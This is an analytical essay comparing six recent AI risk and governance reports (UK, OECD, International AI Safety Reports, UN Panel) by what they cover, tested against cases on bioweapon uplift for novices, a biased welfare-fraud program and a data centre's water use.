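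The paper is about AI in general. The OECD post that introduces it, *AI's potential futures*, includes content recommendation and online sales among its examples of current AI. Both often rely on task-specific software.

The OECD based its priorities on existing research and the views of an expert group on AI futures. The word "priorities" implies that somebody considered a longer list, but the paper's summary doesn't give that list, explain how the experts chose from it, or rank the ten items in each group. Readers of the summary can't tell whether the experts were more worried about cyberattacks or inequality.

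The equal numbers of risks and benefits come from the chosen format and don't measure the strength of the evidence. If the experts had found 14 serious risks and six well-supported benefits, they would have had to cut four risks and add four weaker benefits to fit the format, and the result would still have looked balanced.

The OECD's more recent work on trajectories is about what AI may be able to do, and Bengio and colleagues used it for the scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report. Such scenarios can help a government judge how soon a danger might grow, but they don't cover discrimination or water use. The UN Panel's members use OECD sources for other purposes. These sources include a database of AI incidents and a study of competition in AI infrastructure.

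### What each document covers

In the table, "full section" means a subject has its own section or, in the OECD paper, a place among the priorities. "Passage" means the document has at least one statement about the subject elsewhere. "Absent" means it has no such statement, or only one that excludes the subject. An asterisk marks an absence judged from a document's summary, stated scope or table of contents, so the body may still mention the subject briefly.

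The environment column covers AI's own energy and water use and the pollution it causes. Policy advice means recommending a course of action rather than describing the options.

| Document | Systems covered | Catastrophic risks | Bias and rights | Jobs | Environment | Benefits | Military uses | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Frontier general-purpose AI | Full section | Full section | Full section | Absent | Passage | Passage | Passage |
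| OECD paper, 2024 | AI in general | Full section | Passage | Passage | Absent* | Full section | Absent* | Full section |
| Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose AI | Full section | Full section | Full section | Full section | Passage | Absent | Absent |
| UK Trends Report, 2025 | Mostly frontier language models | Full section | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Passage | Absent* | Absent* |
| Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose AI | Full section | Passage | Full section | Passage | Passage | Absent* | Absent |
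| UN Preliminary Report, 2026 | Non-military AI, mainly general-purpose | Full section | Full section | Full section | Passage | Full section | Absent | Passage |

Some of these cells give a document credit for limited or indirect coverage. The 2026 Safety Report is marked "passage" for the environment because it names energy as a possible bottleneck for AI progress, which is a different concern from environmental damage. The UK paper's single remark on military uses is that a loss of control would be catastrophic only if AI gained some control over systems such as military or financial ones. The OECD's priorities include harms to democracy and worse inequality, which overlap with rights and jobs but don't fully cover either.

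A full section on a subject can also mislead, because it may barely cover a specific problem. The UN report has long sections on human rights but only a few sentences on bias. The table shows where each subject is covered, but looking up a specific problem is a better test of how useful a document is.

### A novice who wants a biological weapon

In 2023, the UK government reported that AI models could explain how to acquire materials for making a dangerous virus and give instructions for the laboratory work. It was unclear whether this gave someone with no laboratory training anything beyond what a web search would, because no study had yet compared the two.

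Researchers at the AI Security Institute later compared two groups of non-experts writing laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, one using frontier models and the other with only the internet. The group using the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are easy to misread because the same ratio can imply very different success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. If only 2% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 9%. A novice with feasible instructions would also still have to obtain the materials and do the work. Even so, the experiment answers the question that the officials had left open two years earlier.

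A minister who read only the Trends Report would learn that AI gives novices measurable help with planning and that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but would learn much less about how experts outside the institute judge the danger. Either edition of the Safety Report covers those views better, because each has a section reviewing the wider research on biological misuse.

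The United Nations report would leave the minister less certain, because it states that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for bioengineered agents but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The Panel's mandate also excludes military programmes. A minister who relied on the OECD paper's summary would learn that governments might draw red lines, but not that biological weapons are an obvious candidate for one, because the summary does not mention them.

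### A biased welfare-scoring system

Now suppose a benefits agency uses an older, task-specific program to predict fraud, and the program wrongly flags claimants from one ethnic group more often than other claimants. The agency says the program cannot discriminate because it never sees anyone's ethnicity.

The UK paper explains that removing race or gender from training data has generally failed to eliminate bias, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details. It adds that developers can reduce bias when they select the data and when they train and test the model. The discussion is limited to frontier models, and its examples come from hiring, lending and healthcare.

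The welfare program does not fit the summit's scope either. According to a diagram in the paper, the summit covered narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities", such as models for bioengineering, and excluded "low risk narrow systems". A program that wrongly stops a family's income is not low risk for the family, but it has no dangerous capability in the summit's sense. The diagram has no category for a simple tool that does serious harm because of how an office uses it.

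The 2025 Safety Report has eight pages on bias, including the difficult trade-offs between reducing it and preserving accuracy and privacy. These pages also concern general-purpose AI, so the minister would have to work out which findings apply to the agency's program. The 2026 edition has little on bias beyond a few examples. The Trends Report has nothing on it, as one would expect after the British government's decision of February 2025. The OECD summary might prompt the minister to ask who is liable for a wrongful accusation, but not how to check the accusations for bias.

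The UN report fits this problem best because it covers task-specific AI. It warns about opaque decisions, suggests human rights impact assessments, and cites a method based on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. A minister who read only this document would know to ask for an explanation of each decision, a way to appeal and an impact assessment, but would not know how to measure the difference in error rates between groups or which measure of fairness to use.

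### A data centre's water use

In the last case, a company wants to build a data centre beside a town whose reservoir is shrinking. Neither British document would help, nor would the OECD summary. A minister who read only the 2026 Safety Report would learn that a shortage of energy might slow AI down, and might conclude that the country should approve more infrastructure.

The UN report could lead the minister to either conclusion. One section lists "reliable energy supply and data centre sites" among the conditions that attract private investment. Another lists water consumption among the growing environmental effects of AI. Someone who read the whole report would know that attracting data centres and conserving water might conflict, but would find no figure for the water a data centre uses.

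The 2025 Safety Report is the only one of the six documents with a full section on the environment, so it is the best place to start. The minister needs to know how much water the site would use in the hottest month, where it would come from, how much would evaporate and how much the reservoir can spare. No international assessment could answer these questions for every town, but one could give a typical range for each type of cooling and list the figures to demand from the developer.

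### Audience, members and commissioning bodies

The intended audience explains much of the difference. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Security officials and developers need to know what a model can do and how easily someone can get around its safeguards, and they have less use for a review of welfare software. The public report largely kept the topics of that earlier work, although the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a summary that cuts through "hype and misinformation".

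The OECD sets out ten policy priorities, which fits its role of advising governments. The UN Panel writes for all member states, many of which have no frontier developers and use languages that current models handle badly. It therefore includes a map of the languages for which AI data and models are available.

Membership explains less, because some people worked on several of the documents. The UK paper's eight outside reviewers included Bengio, who went on to chair the Safety Report and co-chair the UN Panel, and Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, who were senior advisers to both full editions of the Safety Report. All three therefore contributed to a UK paper and a Safety Report with sections on bias, and then to a Safety Report without one. They may have argued against dropping the section, but their presence did not determine the scope.

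The commissioning body is a better guide, though four of the documents depart from what it would predict:

- **The UK paper** was preparation for a summit on frontier safety, yet it has full sections on bias and jobs. A later British government told the country's AI institute not to focus on bias.
- **The OECD paper** gives benefits as many places as risks. Twenty months earlier, OECD (2023) had held a closed workshop on emerging AI risks as part of an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". If the workshop influenced the paper, it did not confine it to catastrophe.
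- **The Trends Report** comes from a security institute, but its authors found that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.
- **The UN report** is supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its authors nevertheless write that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They also call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". Most readers would take both as recommendations.

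The UN mandate also covers "impacts", so one would expect more than a paragraph on the environment. Overall, the mandates predict fairly well which subjects the documents had to cover, but much less reliably what they add or leave out. The two editions of the Safety Report, for example, had the same mandate but differ in what they add and omit.

### Are the documents complementary?

Bengio and colleagues present the Safety Report as a complement to the UN Panel's work. The Panel's members call other assessments valuable but limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". Both statements suggest that an official who reads enough of these documents will get a complete picture.

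This is nearly true on the easiest test, since six of the table's seven subjects have a full section in at least one document. The exception is military uses. But an official should not have to rely on old documents for a technology that changes this quickly. The UK paper said in 2023 that AI agents "often get stuck in loops", which would badly mislead anyone who took it as a description of agents today. Its explanation of why deleting race from the data does not remove bias is much less dated.

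Catastrophic risks, rights, jobs and benefits each have a full section in at least one of the two documents from 2026, and both have full sections on catastrophic risks and jobs. Neither has a full section on the environment, military uses or policy advice. The lack of policy advice is deliberate, because neither document is supposed to include any.

The welfare program reveals a gap that the table doesn't show. The 2025 Safety Report explains the difficulties of reducing bias in general-purpose AI. The UN report covers the kind of system the program uses, but not how to measure its bias, so an official who reads both still has no method for testing the program. The documents are complementary only if at least one of them examines the relevant problem in the relevant kind of system.

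None of the documents deals well with whether the available remedies work, which is probably the question that would matter most to a minister in all three cases. The OECD lists ten policy priorities, but the UN Panel's members say evidence of how well governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". A minister dealing with a biased program would therefore find many suggestions but little evidence to help choose among them.

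The documents are also not fully independent of one another. The UN Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", and the Safety Report uses OECD scenarios. An official who finds the same conclusion in two of these documents should check whether both rely on the same study before treating the second as confirmation.

The documents complement each other best on frontier risks and benefits. An official can get test results from the Trends Report, a wider review of the risks from the Safety Report, and evidence on medicine and farming from the UN Panel. They complement each other least on subjects that each team could reasonably expect another to cover. No organisation is responsible for checking that someone covers these subjects, so one can be dropped from a document without being added to another.
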